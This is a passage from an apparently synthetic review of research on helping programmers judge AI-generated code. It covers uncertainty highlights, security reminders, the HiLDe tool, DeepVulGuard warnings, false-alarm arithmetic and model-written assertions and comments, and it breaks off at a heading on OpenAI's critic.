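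In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) used this score to compare several ways of finding the wrong lines in generated code. They had GPT-4o write solutions to programming problems and ran hidden tests on them. When a solution failed, stronger models looked for the smallest repair that would pass, and the lines changed by that repair counted as wrong. This method produced labels similar to those in the highlighting experiment, but for more than a thousand problems and without human programmers.

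| Signal for GPT-4o's code | Skill before rescaling | Skill after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Comparison with five other answers | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| The model's own rating of each line | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| Probe using a small model | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Probe using a larger model | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Rescaling adjusts the probabilities using some examples with known answers. Even after this adjustment, generation probability was almost useless, which is consistent with the null result with programmers. The best signals came from probes, which are small classifiers trained on the internal state of a second language model as it processes the code. They predict which lines are likely to need repair. The second model can be much smaller than the one that wrote the code.

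A skill of 0.22 still leaves many mistakes. The invented tool above has a slightly higher skill. If it highlighted the 20 lines with a 60% chance of being wrong, 8 of them would be correct, and it would miss 8 of the 20 wrong lines. The highlights in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues were far more accurate, at least in Base 7 and Most Common Word.

The probes also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of code. Gros and Devanbu trained them on short, self-contained problems and then tested them on functions from popular GitHub projects, where their skill for GPT-4o's lines was at most 0.08. Comparing several answers worked better there, with a skill of 0.19. In this method, the model writes the program five more times and the tool marks whatever changes between versions. The method depends on the model making different mistakes each time, but Richter and Papadakis found that newer models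 often repeat the same wrong interpretation.

### Confident mistakes

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested whether a model's confidence indicates that a whole program works. They found that, in four open code models, confidence was nearly the same for programs that passed their tests and programs that failed. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.962 for passing programs and 0.956 for failing ones.

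Averages might hide a few low-confidence tokens in the failing programs, which are the ones a probability-based tool would highlight. Rathnasuriya and Yang therefore looked separately at the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the confidence gap between passing and failing programs was somewhat larger for these tokens (0.703 for passing programs and 0.651 for failing ones). On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the gap reversed (0.602 for passing programs and 0.730 for failing ones), so a tool that highlighted this model's improbable tokens would have cast more doubt on the correct programs than on the incorrect ones. None of the tenth of BigCodeBench programs in which CodeLlama was most confident passed, although 6.5% of all its programs did.

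The researchers also tested 23 measures of uncertainty on two benchmarks. They scored each by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failing program as riskier than a randomly chosen passing one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No measure scored above 0.70, and the best one varied with the model and the benchmark. Rescaling made the probabilities more realistic but not more informative. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, an extended version of MBPP, it cut the Brier score of average confidence from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill score was about 0.001, which means the rescaled probabilities were hardly better than giving every program the average pass rate.

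These models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), so the results may not hold for the much larger ones behind current assistants. Measures designed for code may also do better. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) reports an average of 0.776 on the same 0-to-1 scale for a combination of three signals, including whether different versions of a program behave alike when run, compared with 0.696 for the best method developed for ordinary text.

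These newer studies tested the signals without asking programmers to decide whether to accept a suggestion, so a higher skill score doesn't establish that programmers would over-rely on suggestions less. Gros and Devanbu cite the highlighting experiment as evidence that developers would benefit from accurate marks, but that experiment showed benefits for speed and editing, not for the correctness of the final code.

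### Highlights that link the request to the code

A highlight can also show what a piece of code is for, without estimating whether it is wrong. *XSearch* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a search engine that finds existing code matching a written request. The engine divides the request into requirements, looks for the lines that carry out each one, and colours both the requirements and the lines. A programmer might ask for a function that merges two dictionaries (Python's tables of keys and values) and overwrites the values of existing keys. One search result shares many words with the request and merges the dictionaries, but it keeps the old values because it has no code to overwrite them.

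This lets programmers notice missing code, which highlighting doubtful tokens can't do. If a requirement has no matching code, they have a reason to look more closely.

Liu and colleagues tested the display with 20 students and research staff. Ten saw the highlights, and the other ten saw only the code. Each person did 20 Python tasks, choosing the one correct function out of five each time. The wrong ones were plausible results from another search engine.

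| | Code only | With highlights | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 69.5% | 80.0% | 0.030 |
| Time for all tasks | 2,863 seconds | 1,775 seconds | 0.019 |

People with highlights made about two more correct choices out of 20 and needed 38% less time. This is one of the few results in the field where an aid improved both accuracy and speed. In interviews, people without highlights said they had often picked a function because it contained words from the request.

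The groups were less alike than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues paired people with similar backgrounds and split each pair between the groups, but their averages by experience are only possible if the highlight group had five experts and four novices, and the code-only group had three experts and six novices. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because experts in the code-only group chose correctly less often than novices (66.7% against 75.0%). But the paper's claim that intermediate programmers benefited most is poorly supported, because their accuracy figures (85% with highlights and 45% without) each seem to come from one person. Novices worked faster with highlights but were hardly more accurate (76.3% against 75.0%).

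The candidates were existing functions found through code search, not code that an AI system had written for the request. One of the five was always right, and the task was to find it. Someone validating a code suggestion often has only one candidate, which may be wrong, and the study doesn't show whether the highlights would help them reject it. The tasks also came from CodeSearchNet, the code collection the researchers had used to train XSearch, so the links may have been more accurate than they would be on other code.

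AI suggestions may also be wrong in ways that links between the request and the code don't reveal. A search result can lack a requirement because its author was solving a different problem, whereas an assistant usually tries to address everything in the request. If a suggestion converts seconds to hours by dividing by 60, the highlights could correctly link "convert seconds to hours" to the division. The programmer would see that the suggestion has code for the requirement, but would still have to notice that the constant should be 3600.

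## Security aids for suggested code

A suggestion can do everything the request asks for and still be insecure. For example, a program that connects to a server over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, should verify the server's identity by checking its certificate before sending any data. Code that accepts every certificate still connects, transfers data and passes an ordinary test, but an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read whatever the program sends. To find this kind of defect, the programmer has to think of the attack first, because running the code on normal inputs won't reveal it.

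### Security checking without an aid

Professional developers often miss such flaws even when they know that someone will assess the security of their code. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 freelance Java developers two tasks. One was to open a secure connection like the one above, and the other was to write the authorisation step for a desktop program that counts the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot and the other without any AI tool. They had two hours in total and could search the web. The researchers told participants that they would evaluate the code for both correctness and security.

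Copilot helped participants write working code, especially for the more complex task. It did not significantly improve security, and no one produced a fully secure implementation with or without it. Only two participants considered security in their prompts, and many did not realise that their final code was insecure. When the researchers later gave Copilot prompts aimed at particular security problems, it avoided some of the errors but not all. However, "fully secure" is a high bar. In the connection task alone, a developer would fail by choosing an outdated protocol, not checking the certificate or not checking the server's name.

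Earlier experiments produced mixed results on whether AI assistance makes code less secure. Among those that Mousavi and colleagues review, one with 47 people found that participants wrote less secure code when they had an assistant, and one with 58 students found an increase of at most 10% in critical flaws. Another, with 25 people, found that Copilot improved security, but only for more complex problems. Differences in the tools and tasks may explain the mixed results.

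Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched how developers deal with security when nobody asks them to. They interviewed 15 professionals about security, and 14 of them then did a coding task with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. Participants could choose between adding a way for users to update their profiles, setting up a new project and debugging a file upload. None of the task descriptions included security requirements. The paper's abstract states that no participant specified any in their first prompt, although they had all just spent part of the session talking about security. (Another passage gives the number as 12 of 14.)

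Two of the 14 participants each caught a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the submitted data instead of the login session, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending a different user ID. The other had the agent fix the reported bug, then asked it whether any security concerns remained. The agent pointed out that attackers could overload the system with requests, a risk the participant hadn't thought of. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

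The study was small, and the stakes were low. One participant was satisfied with the agent's code but said he wouldn't have been satisfied with it in his actual job. Still, the interviews had probably made people more alert to security than they normally are, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

### Asking for secure code

The simplest remedy is to remind the programmer. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, tested a reminder with 80 freelance developers who had to store users' passwords for a website. A secure program stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The program also adds a random value, called a salt, so that identical passwords get different hashes. The hash function should be slow, because otherwise an attacker who steals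 the database can try huge numbers of guesses in a short time.

The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One group received no special instruction, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one read the sentence "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely", and one received both instructions. The security instruction significantly improved code security, and the instruction to use AI did not weaken this effect. People who received both instructions also scored higher on security than people who didn't use AI at all. This last comparison is weaker evidence because many participants used AI without having to, so those who avoided it had chosen to do so and may have differed in other ways.

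The result doesn't contradict the study by Mousavi and colleagues, in which all participants knew that security mattered but none succeeded completely. That experiment had no group without this information, so it can't show how much the information helped. Password storage also has a well-known solution that an assistant can supply on request, so a reminder may be more effective there than in a task with several less familiar pitfalls.

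A tool could automatically add a security reminder to the programmer's prompt. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 web applications written by two coding agents. Adding a fixed paragraph of security requirements reduced the number of reported security problems by about a third with both agents. Such a prompt makes the suggestion safer before the programmer sees it, but the programmer still has to find the remaining two thirds of the problems through validation. An agent that adds security features also chooses which outside packages to install, and these may have weaknesses that are not visible in the generated code.

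### How HiLDe works

HiLDe, an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code, tries to point programmers to the risky choices in a suggestion and give them something better to choose. Suppose a programmer is writing a function that registers new users and has reached the line that hashes the password. The assistant suggests SHA-256, a hash function that is too fast for this purpose. HiLDe then takes these steps:

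1. The model that writes the code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, returns the suggestion along with the most probable alternative tokens at each point. At the name of the hash function, these might include scrypt, a much slower function.
2. For each alternative token, the same model writes the rest of the line.
3. A second, smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, compares each new line with the original. It explains the difference, classifies the alternative as significant, minor or incorrect, and gives it an importance score between 0 and 1.
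4. The editor colours a few tokens red where the choice seems both uncertain and important.
5. The programmer opens a coloured token and sees the alternatives, each with a short comment such as "Memory-hard password hashing". Hovering over one brings up a longer explanation.
6. If the programmer picks scrypt, the code model rewrites everything after that point. It writes ten versions, and HiLDe keeps the one most similar to the original code, because people in early trials didn't expect one choice to change the rest of the suggestion.

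The fourth step is meant to avoid the weakness of plain probability highlights, which had not helped programmers in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. HiLDe starts with the entropy of each choice, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the possible tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

It then uses the importance scores to adjust the probabilities of the alternatives. The table illustrates this with invented numbers and a simplified adjustment, which multiplies their probabilities by the importance score and rescales the total to 1.

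| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy | Importance | Corrected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a variable | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.57 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Hash function | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.57 |

The variable name has much higher entropy than the hash function. After the correction, the hash function ranks first, even though the model gave it a 90% probability.

HiLDe can't offer a secure function that isn't among the larger model's probable tokens, and if the smaller model rates the function's importance too low, the programmer may never open the list. The researchers also tuned the smaller model's instructions slightly towards security, so HiLDe partly displays uncertainty in general and partly gives security advice.

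### The experiment with 18 programmers

*HiLDe* compared its tool with an ordinary assistant in a within-subjects experiment with 16 students and two professional engineers. All of them rated their Python as advanced or expert and used AI assistants at least a few times a week, but they rated their knowledge of software security at only 2.1 out of 5 on average. Each participant did two tasks with HiLDe and two with the ordinary assistant, and nine started with each tool. The ordinary assistant used the same code model and could show up to five complete suggestions, without highlights or explanations.

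| Task | Language | Typical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Store a user's password and cryptographic keys in a database | Python | Weak hashing, unsafe source of random numbers |
| Read a file only if it is in a permitted folder | Python | Access to files elsewhere, running code hidden in the file |
| Write three random numbers to a file | C | Unsafe use of memory |
| Ask for a name and store it | C | Unsafe use of memory |

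The researchers chose tasks and prompts that tended to make the model write vulnerable code. They asked participants to submit code they would feel comfortable adding to a public project, without telling them to focus on security. Participants had 15 minutes per task, a set of basic tests and web access, but no other AI tools.

| | HiLDe | Ordinary assistant | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities per participant | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
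| Share of the 42 deliberate repairs | 71% | 29% | – |
| Time before accepting a suggestion | 76.2 | 35.6 | < 0.001 |
| Time per task | 515 | 396 | 0.053 |
| Mental demand (1–5) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Effort (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Confidence in the solution | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code with HiLDe than with the ordinary assistant. The averages correspond to totals of 48 and 70 vulnerabilities, so HiLDe's users still submitted a lot of insecure code. The basic tests would not have revealed these problems, because the code passed them in 70 of 72 attempts.

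The totals alone don't show that people made better decisions, because both assistants sometimes happened to suggest secure code that participants only had to accept. The researchers searched the session logs for cases where participants deliberately replaced insecure code with something safer. They found 42, about 30 with HiLDe and 12 with the ordinary assistant. The difference of 18 repairs is close to the difference of 22 vulnerabilities. One repair doesn't necessarily remove exactly one vulnerability from the final count, but the similarity suggests that luck with the suggestions explains little of the gain.

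In the task that asks for a name, the model suggested scanf, a C function that can write past the end of the memory reserved for the text. In a typical repair, one participant saw the highlight on scanf, opened the alternatives, read that fgets limits the number of characters, and chose it. Another participant, using the ordinary assistant, reviewed several complete suggestions, including some secure ones, but accepted an insecure one despite recalling hearing that scanf might not be secure.

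With the extra care, participants spent about twice as long on a suggestion before accepting it and about 30% longer on the whole task, although the second difference narrowly missed significance. (The paper gives no unit for these times, but they fit the 15-minute limit only if they are in seconds, which would make the increase about two minutes per task.) The researchers present the longer time before acceptance as a sign of less over-reliance. It is weaker evidence than the count of vulnerabilities in the final code, because people often accept a suggestion first and check it later.

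Workload ratings hardly differed, but three participants said that the highlights or the number of options could be overwhelming. Some participants also made a new choice and then lost earlier ones when HiLDe rewrote the code. Most of them redid the lost choices, but others found this too much work and left the code as it was.

The paper's conclusions about trust and confidence are less convincing. According to the text, participants trusted AI-generated code significantly more with HiLDe, but the reported averages show the opposite (3.39 with HiLDe and 3.72 with the ordinary assistant, p = 0.02). The researchers also conclude that HiLDe gave participants a more accurate sense of how correct their code was, because their confidence stayed the same while their code improved. But participants' confidence would also have stayed the same if they did not realize that their code had become safer.

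### The file-path weakness

HiLDe's users did worse than users of the ordinary assistant on one kind of weakness. In the file task, the program must read a file only if it is in the folder /safedir. An attacker can get around the obvious solution, checking whether the path starts with /safedir, in two ways. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so /safedir/../secret.yml passes this check but leads outside the folder. An attacker might also use a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. In Python, calling abspath on the path before the check resolves the dots, and calling realpath instead also follows links.

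| Path | Actual file | Check alone | With abspath | With realpath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/settings.yml | Inside the folder | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| /safedir/../secret.yml | Outside | Wrongly accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| /safedir/link.yml, which points to /secret.yml | Outside | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Rejects |

Participants often picked `abspath` from HiLDe's alternatives, but it solved only half of the problem. None of them used `realpath`, so their code remained open to attacks through symbolic links. The only person who fixed the weakness completely used the ordinary assistant and looked up the documentation.

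This could be a coincidence, but it illustrates a risk of choosing from a list. Someone who replaces a bad option with a better one may reasonably think they have solved the problem, and they cannot tell from the list that the best option is missing. In this case, reading the documentation worked better than comparing the alternatives.

### Which part of HiLDe helped?

Unlike the ordinary assistant, HiLDe shows programmers where to look, offers alternatives for a single choice, explains them and rewrites the code to match. The experiment shows that these features together worked better than the ordinary assistant, but it can't show how much each one contributed.

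Some of the gain probably came from the wider range of options. In the password task, the ordinary assistant always suggested SHA-256 without a salt, and everyone who used it submitted insecure password hashing. HiLDe's lists included scrypt and another slow function. People can't choose a function they have never seen, so this part of the gain reflects what the tools suggested more than how well participants could judge code.

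The explanations seem to have mattered too. When the ordinary assistant did show safer alternatives, several participants couldn't tell what made them different. One chose the safer function `safe_load` but admitted they didn't know what it meant. Another, who had already used HiLDe, wished the ordinary assistant had HiLDe's comments explaining each difference. Participants in the earlier highlighting experiment had also asked for explanations.

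To separate these effects, researchers could give one group the highlights alone, another the alternatives without explanations, and a third a plain suggestion with a short list of security comments. If a comment such as "SHA-256 is too fast for passwords" led the third group to make the same repairs as HiLDe's users, much of HiLDe's machinery would be unnecessary. Researchers could also add the security instruction from the study by Yardim and colleagues to the ordinary assistant, since a single sentence takes far less computation than generating and analysing dozens of alternatives.

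Another limitation is that the tasks were chosen to produce vulnerable suggestions. HiLDe's lists also contain worse options, such as the outdated hash function MD5. The experiment doesn't measure how often people would replace secure code with one of these, or how much time they would waste on suggestions that need no change.

### Security warnings on developers' own code

A warning is more direct than a list of alternatives because it marks a particular line as dangerous. In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) built DeepVulGuard, a tool that gives such warnings, and had 17 developers at Microsoft try it on projects they worked on or knew well.

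When a developer asks DeepVulGuard to scan a file, CodeBERT, a small language model, looks for 27 types of vulnerability. The researchers trained it on 1.3 million alerts from CodeQL, an established code scanner. GPT-4 then checks each suspicious line and answers yes or no on whether the vulnerability is there. If the answer is yes, the editor marks the line and shows an explanation. The developer can also ask GPT-4 for a corrected version, discuss it in a chat, and accept or reject it.

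DeepVulGuard found only 32% of the known vulnerabilities in a benchmark of Python projects, but 80% of its warnings were correct. That was just accurate enough for the tool to look usable, because the researchers cite an earlier survey in which most developers were willing to tolerate false alarms if they made up no more than a fifth of all warnings.

The tool did much worse on the developers' own code. The 17 participants, who had a median of 11 years of experience, scanned more than 1.7 million lines. They commented directly on 51 warnings from the version with the GPT-4 filter and considered 18% of them useful. They dismissed another 51% because the tool lacked context. In one case, it warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious website, but the developer knew that the address came from an internal database that outsiders couldn't change. In the remaining 31%, the tool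 had misread harmless code, for example by treating ordinary fixed text as a password.

The proposed corrections were little better. Participants considered 6 of 24 useful. The others had various problems:

| Problem with the correction | Share of 24 |
|---|---|
| Did not suit the project, for instance by ignoring its existing safety functions | 21% |
| Did not remove the vulnerability | 21% |
| Ended up in the wrong place or with the wrong indentation | 17% |
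| Broke something that had worked | 8% |
| Contained only instructions instead of working code | 8% |

Each correction is also a code suggestion that someone has to validate. A misplaced line is easy to notice, but a correction that leaves the vulnerability in place could make a developer think the problem is gone.

Thirty percent of participants said they had lost trust in the tool after seeing many false alarms, but 59% said they would keep using it. Most wanted it to scan in the background because they rarely stop to check for security issues. Some misunderstood the confidence score beside each warning and used it to decide which problems were most important, although it showed how sure the model was, not how much damage the vulnerability could do.

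The developers' judgments don't establish whether the warnings were correct. One participant agreed that a warning about a sensitive key file identified a vulnerability, but dismissed it because anyone who could read the file would already have access to everything else. Others may have dismissed correct warnings. The participants were probably better judges than most, since they knew their projects well and more than half had expertise in building code analysis tools. But security aids exist partly because developers overlook real problems, and the participants' opinions alone can't show how often they did so here.

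The study had no control group, so it can't show whether DeepVulGuard made anyone's code safer. It also didn't test whether people accept or reject AI suggestions, since participants scanned existing projects. Steenhoek and colleagues mention an earlier controlled study in which a similar tool cut the time to diagnose and fix a vulnerability from 10–15 minutes to 3–4, but that study had only six participants and one bug. Its participants also had a real vulnerability to fix, while the Microsoft developers spent most of their effort on warnings that turned out not to be useful.

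### Why most warnings can be false alarms

The Microsoft projects differed from the benchmark. Most were in C# or TypeScript, which made up only 6% of the training data, and many of the lines depended on code elsewhere in the project. Also, a detector that looks good in a test may produce mostly false alarms in practice because most ordinary code isn't vulnerable.

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 code suggestions, of which 5% are vulnerable. It catches 80% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

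| | Vulnerable (50) | Safe (950) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Only 40 of the 135 warnings are right, or about 30%. The detector is wrong about a safe suggestion just one time in ten, but there are so many safe suggestions that their false alarms outnumber the correct warnings by more than two to one. In general, if b is the share of suggestions that are vulnerable, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of safe suggestions that it flags, then

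share of warnings that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on b:

| Suggestions that are vulnerable | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 84% |

The last row is plausible. Mousavi and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 40% of Copilot's suggestions, in situations chosen because they were risky. A tool that warns only about code that handles passwords, payments or files from strangers would therefore raise fewer false alarms than one that uses the same detector to scan everything.

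For a tool that scans every suggestion, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more vulnerabilities. If 5% of suggestions are vulnerable, a detector that caught all of them but also flagged 10% of safe suggestions would be right in only 34% of its warnings. A detector that caught 80% of them and flagged 2% of safe suggestions would be right in 68%. Developers seem to want 80% of warnings to be right, and to reach that, the second detector could flag only about 1% of safe suggestions.

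A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth checking. If a check catches 80% of vulnerabilities and a missed one wastes half an hour, then by the inequality in the first section, checking a random suggestion is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes of the developer's time. A warning raises the chance of a vulnerability from 5% to 30%, which makes the check worth about 7 minutes. A three-minute check is therefore worthwhile, even though it will probably find nothing. Checking is even more worthwhile if a missed vulnerability could lead to a serious security breach, which would do far more harm than the loss of half an hour.

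Programmers may stop looking at warnings after the first few false alarms, as the loss of trust in DeepVulGuard suggests. They may also assume that a suggestion without a warning is safe. With the invented detector, this is fairly reasonable, because only 1.2% of the suggestions without a warning are vulnerable. But if it caught just 32% of vulnerabilities, as DeepVulGuard did on the benchmark, 3.8% of those suggestions would be vulnerable, hardly lower than the 5% among all suggestions.

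### Do people follow a correct warning?

*Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) examined security reminders, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on storing passwords. In the study, 76 freelance developers completed a password-storage task with four conditions. In three of the conditions, participants used a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

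These measures made participants more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those who learned that the AI's recommendation was insecure accepted a weak implementation that they mistakenly believed was secure, and many were confident in their choice. The warning was correct and concerned one of the best-known mistakes in password storage.

The 32% doesn't show how well warnings work, because that depends on how many similar people would have accepted the code without one. If 90% would have, the warning prevented most of the over-reliance, but if only 35% would have, it did almost nothing. A summary of the study by Bappy and colleagues reports that the reminders and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code but doesn't mention such an effect for the warnings.

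The assistant also always recommended insecure code, so the warnings were never wrong. Developers who see two false alarms for every correct warning may well learn to ignore warnings, or may start rejecting safe code out of caution. Studies that could measure both effects are hard to find. They would have to mix safe and vulnerable suggestions in realistic proportions, let the detector make its usual mistakes, and randomly assign which developers see the warnings.

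## Assertions and bug reports written by a model

The security warnings, assertions, explanations and reviews that a model writes to help a programmer check a suggestion may be wrong, so the programmer has to judge them as well as the code. When one of these aids disagrees with the code, the mistake may be in the aid, and even when they agree, both may be wrong in the same way, especially if one model wrote both.

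An assertion is a statement in code that must be true when the program reaches it. If it is false, the program stops with an error. The following function returns the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats:

```
def common(a, b):
    shared = set()
    for x in a:
        for y in b:
            if x == y:
                shared.add(x)
    return sorted(list(shared))
```

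A model might write any of these assertions about the result:

| | Assertion |
|---|---|
| Correct and complete | `result == sorted(set(a) & set(b))` |
| Incomplete | `all(x in a and x in b for x in result) and result == sorted(set(result))` |
| Wrong | `result == sorted([x for x in a if x in b and result.count(x) == 1])` |

The function and the last two assertions come, with different variable names, from Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. If a is [1, 1, 2] and b is [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The assertions would respond to three possible results as follows:

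| Result | Correct and complete | Incomplete | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1], which is right | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| [ ], which is wrong | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| [1, 1], which is wrong | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The incomplete assertion checks every value in the result but not whether any are missing, so it accepts an empty list. The wrong assertion keeps both copies of the 1 from the first list, so it rejects the right answer. It passes on both examples in the function's documentation because neither has a repeated value in the first list. A programmer who trusts the wrong assertion might change code that already works, and one who trusts the incomplete assertion might keep code that returns too few values.

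### How well programmers judge assertions

Kaufman and colleagues took 26 functions from HumanEval and paired each with one correct and one wrong assertion written by older OpenAI models. They counted an assertion as correct if it never failed on a correct result, so the incomplete assertion above was correct by their definition. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, each received ten functions with one assertion per function. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it accurately. The experiment therefore measured only how well people judged the assertions.

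Participants judged 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the wrong ones correctly (p < 0.001). The paper expresses the difference as an odds ratio of 2.94. The odds of a correct judgement are the share of correct judgements divided by the share of mistakes:

correct assertions: 73.9 / 26.1 = 2.83

wrong assertions: 49.0 / 51.0 = 0.96

odds ratio: 2.83 / 0.96 = 2.9.

This doesn't mean that people were right three times as often, since 73.9% is only about one and a half times 49.0%.

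Participants had some ability to tell correct assertions from wrong ones, though not much. Their 49% score on wrong assertions is close to the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin, but they leaned towards accepting. If half of the assertions were correct, participants accepted about 62% of all assertions. Someone who accepted 62% at random would get 62% of the correct assertions right and only 38% of the wrong ones. Participants scored about 11 points higher on each.

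That may be too little to be useful when most assertions are correct. If 90 out of 100 are correct, a programmer with these rates would reject about 23 correct assertions and accept about 5 wrong ones. That makes 28 mistakes, compared with 10 for someone who accepted everything. People might be less suspicious if they knew that most assertions were correct, but then they would probably miss more of the wrong ones.

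Participants were about equally confident whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether they had judged it correctly or not, with average ratings between 3.98 and 4.14 out of 5. Their experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models didn't predict their accuracy.

The averages hide large differences between functions. Kaufman and colleagues picked out five, three with the largest gaps between the two assertions and two with the smallest:

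| Function | Correct assertion judged correctly | Wrong assertion judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| common | 92% | 10% |
| has_close_elements | 77% | 18% |
| choose_num | 61% | 60% |
| any_int | 82% | 75% |
| match_parens | 18% | 82% |

The figures for `common` would fit 12 of 13 people and 1 of 10, so the percentages for single functions are rough. For `match_parens`, the usual pattern was reversed, and most people rejected the correct assertion. A general tendency to trust the AI can't explain these rejections.

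Participants took 123 seconds on average when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted it as correct. For correct assertions, they took about the same time whichever answer they gave. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who found a silent defect also took longer, but they had to repair it, which participants here did not. Some of the extra time here may still have gone into confirming a suspicion they already had, so the result doesn't establish that reading more slowly would catch more errors.

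### How people reached their judgements

The researchers then asked ten more people to think aloud while they judged assertions for the five functions in the table. Many compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause, which works well when the assertion omits a clause. For example, one participant noticed that an assertion about whole numbers never checked that the values were whole numbers. The method works badly for the wrong assertion about `common`, which mentions shared values, sorting and a count of one. Each part seems to match something in the documentation, and the error shows only when someone tries a list with a repeated value.

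In 18 of the 29 cases where people thought an assertion was wrong, they worked through an example on which it would fail. In 14 of these, they were confirming a suspicion they already had. Judgements that involved intuition were mistaken more often (7 of 12) than those that did not (4 of 38). However, people may have relied on intuition mainly when an assertion was hard to judge.

The ten people who thought aloud were right in 39 of 50 cases (78%). The accuracy rates from the main experiment would give only about 56% for the same functions and the same mix of correct and wrong assertions. The groups were small and may have differed in skill, and all ten who thought aloud also saw an accurate comment. But explaining each judgement to a researcher may well have made people check more carefully than they would alone.

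Participants in the main experiment also rated how completely each assertion described the function. Kaufman and colleagues conclude from these ratings that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The evidence is weak, because the ratings correlated at only 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertions could detect.

### Comments that explain the assertion

The experiment's original purpose was to test whether comments in plain English help people judge assertions. Some participants' assertions had no comment, and the rest had one of four kinds. The examples all describe the incomplete assertion about common:

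| Comment | Example | Difference from the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every returned value is in both lists, and the result is sorted and has no repeats | None |
| Over-specified | The same, but each value must also appear exactly once in both lists | Adds a condition |
| Under-specified | Every returned value is in both lists, and the result is sorted | Leaves out a condition |
| Incorrect | The result contains all values that the lists share | Adds one condition and leaves out others |

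The incorrect comment accurately describes what the function should do but misdescribes the assertion, which doesn't check for missing values. A programmer who compared the comment with the documentation would find that they matched and might not notice that the assertion omitted this check.

The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. The comments also took time to read, and people spent about 115 seconds on an assertion with an exact comment, compared with about 94 seconds on one without a comment.

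Under-specified comments may have made participants' judgements less accurate. The odds of a correct judgement were 0.58 times as high with them as with exact comments (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% without any comment, and the odds ratio implies roughly 67% with exact comments. Participants were also more confident with under-specified comments than without a comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). The evidence for higher confidence is fairly good, but the evidence for lower accuracy is weak because the experiment allowed many comparisons between comment types and the researchers did not correct for them.

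### Comments make people use more AI code

Comments can also affect what people do with the code. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 173 programmers were each given one of five LeetCode problems to solve in JavaScript. They first worked alone for up to ten minutes. They then saw a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and had up to ten more minutes to improve their own code. They could copy the whole solution, use parts of it or ignore it.

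Li and colleagues measured adoption by how similar the submitted code was to ChatGPT's, based on identical lines and program structure but not comments. People who saw the commented version adopted more of the code (coefficient 0.336, p = 0.027), and the effect didn't noticeably depend on their expertise.

All of ChatGPT's solutions were correct, so the experiment can't show whether comments improved people's judgement. The comments may have reduced under-reliance by helping participants understand good code, but they may also have made the code look more trustworthy, which would increase over-reliance when the code was wrong. One participant in the LEAP experiment did trust an incorrect comment about how the code resolved ties. An experiment would need both correct and wrong solutions to separate these explanations. Comments that improve judgement should increase adoption of correct solutions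 and reduce adoption of wrong ones.

Adoption doesn't show whether the final program was better. Someone who had already solved the problem had no reason to copy ChatGPT's version, so low similarity to it was not a mistake in that case. Li and colleagues advise makers of AI tools to include comments to raise adoption, but higher adoption benefits programmers only if the code is good.

### OpenAI's critic

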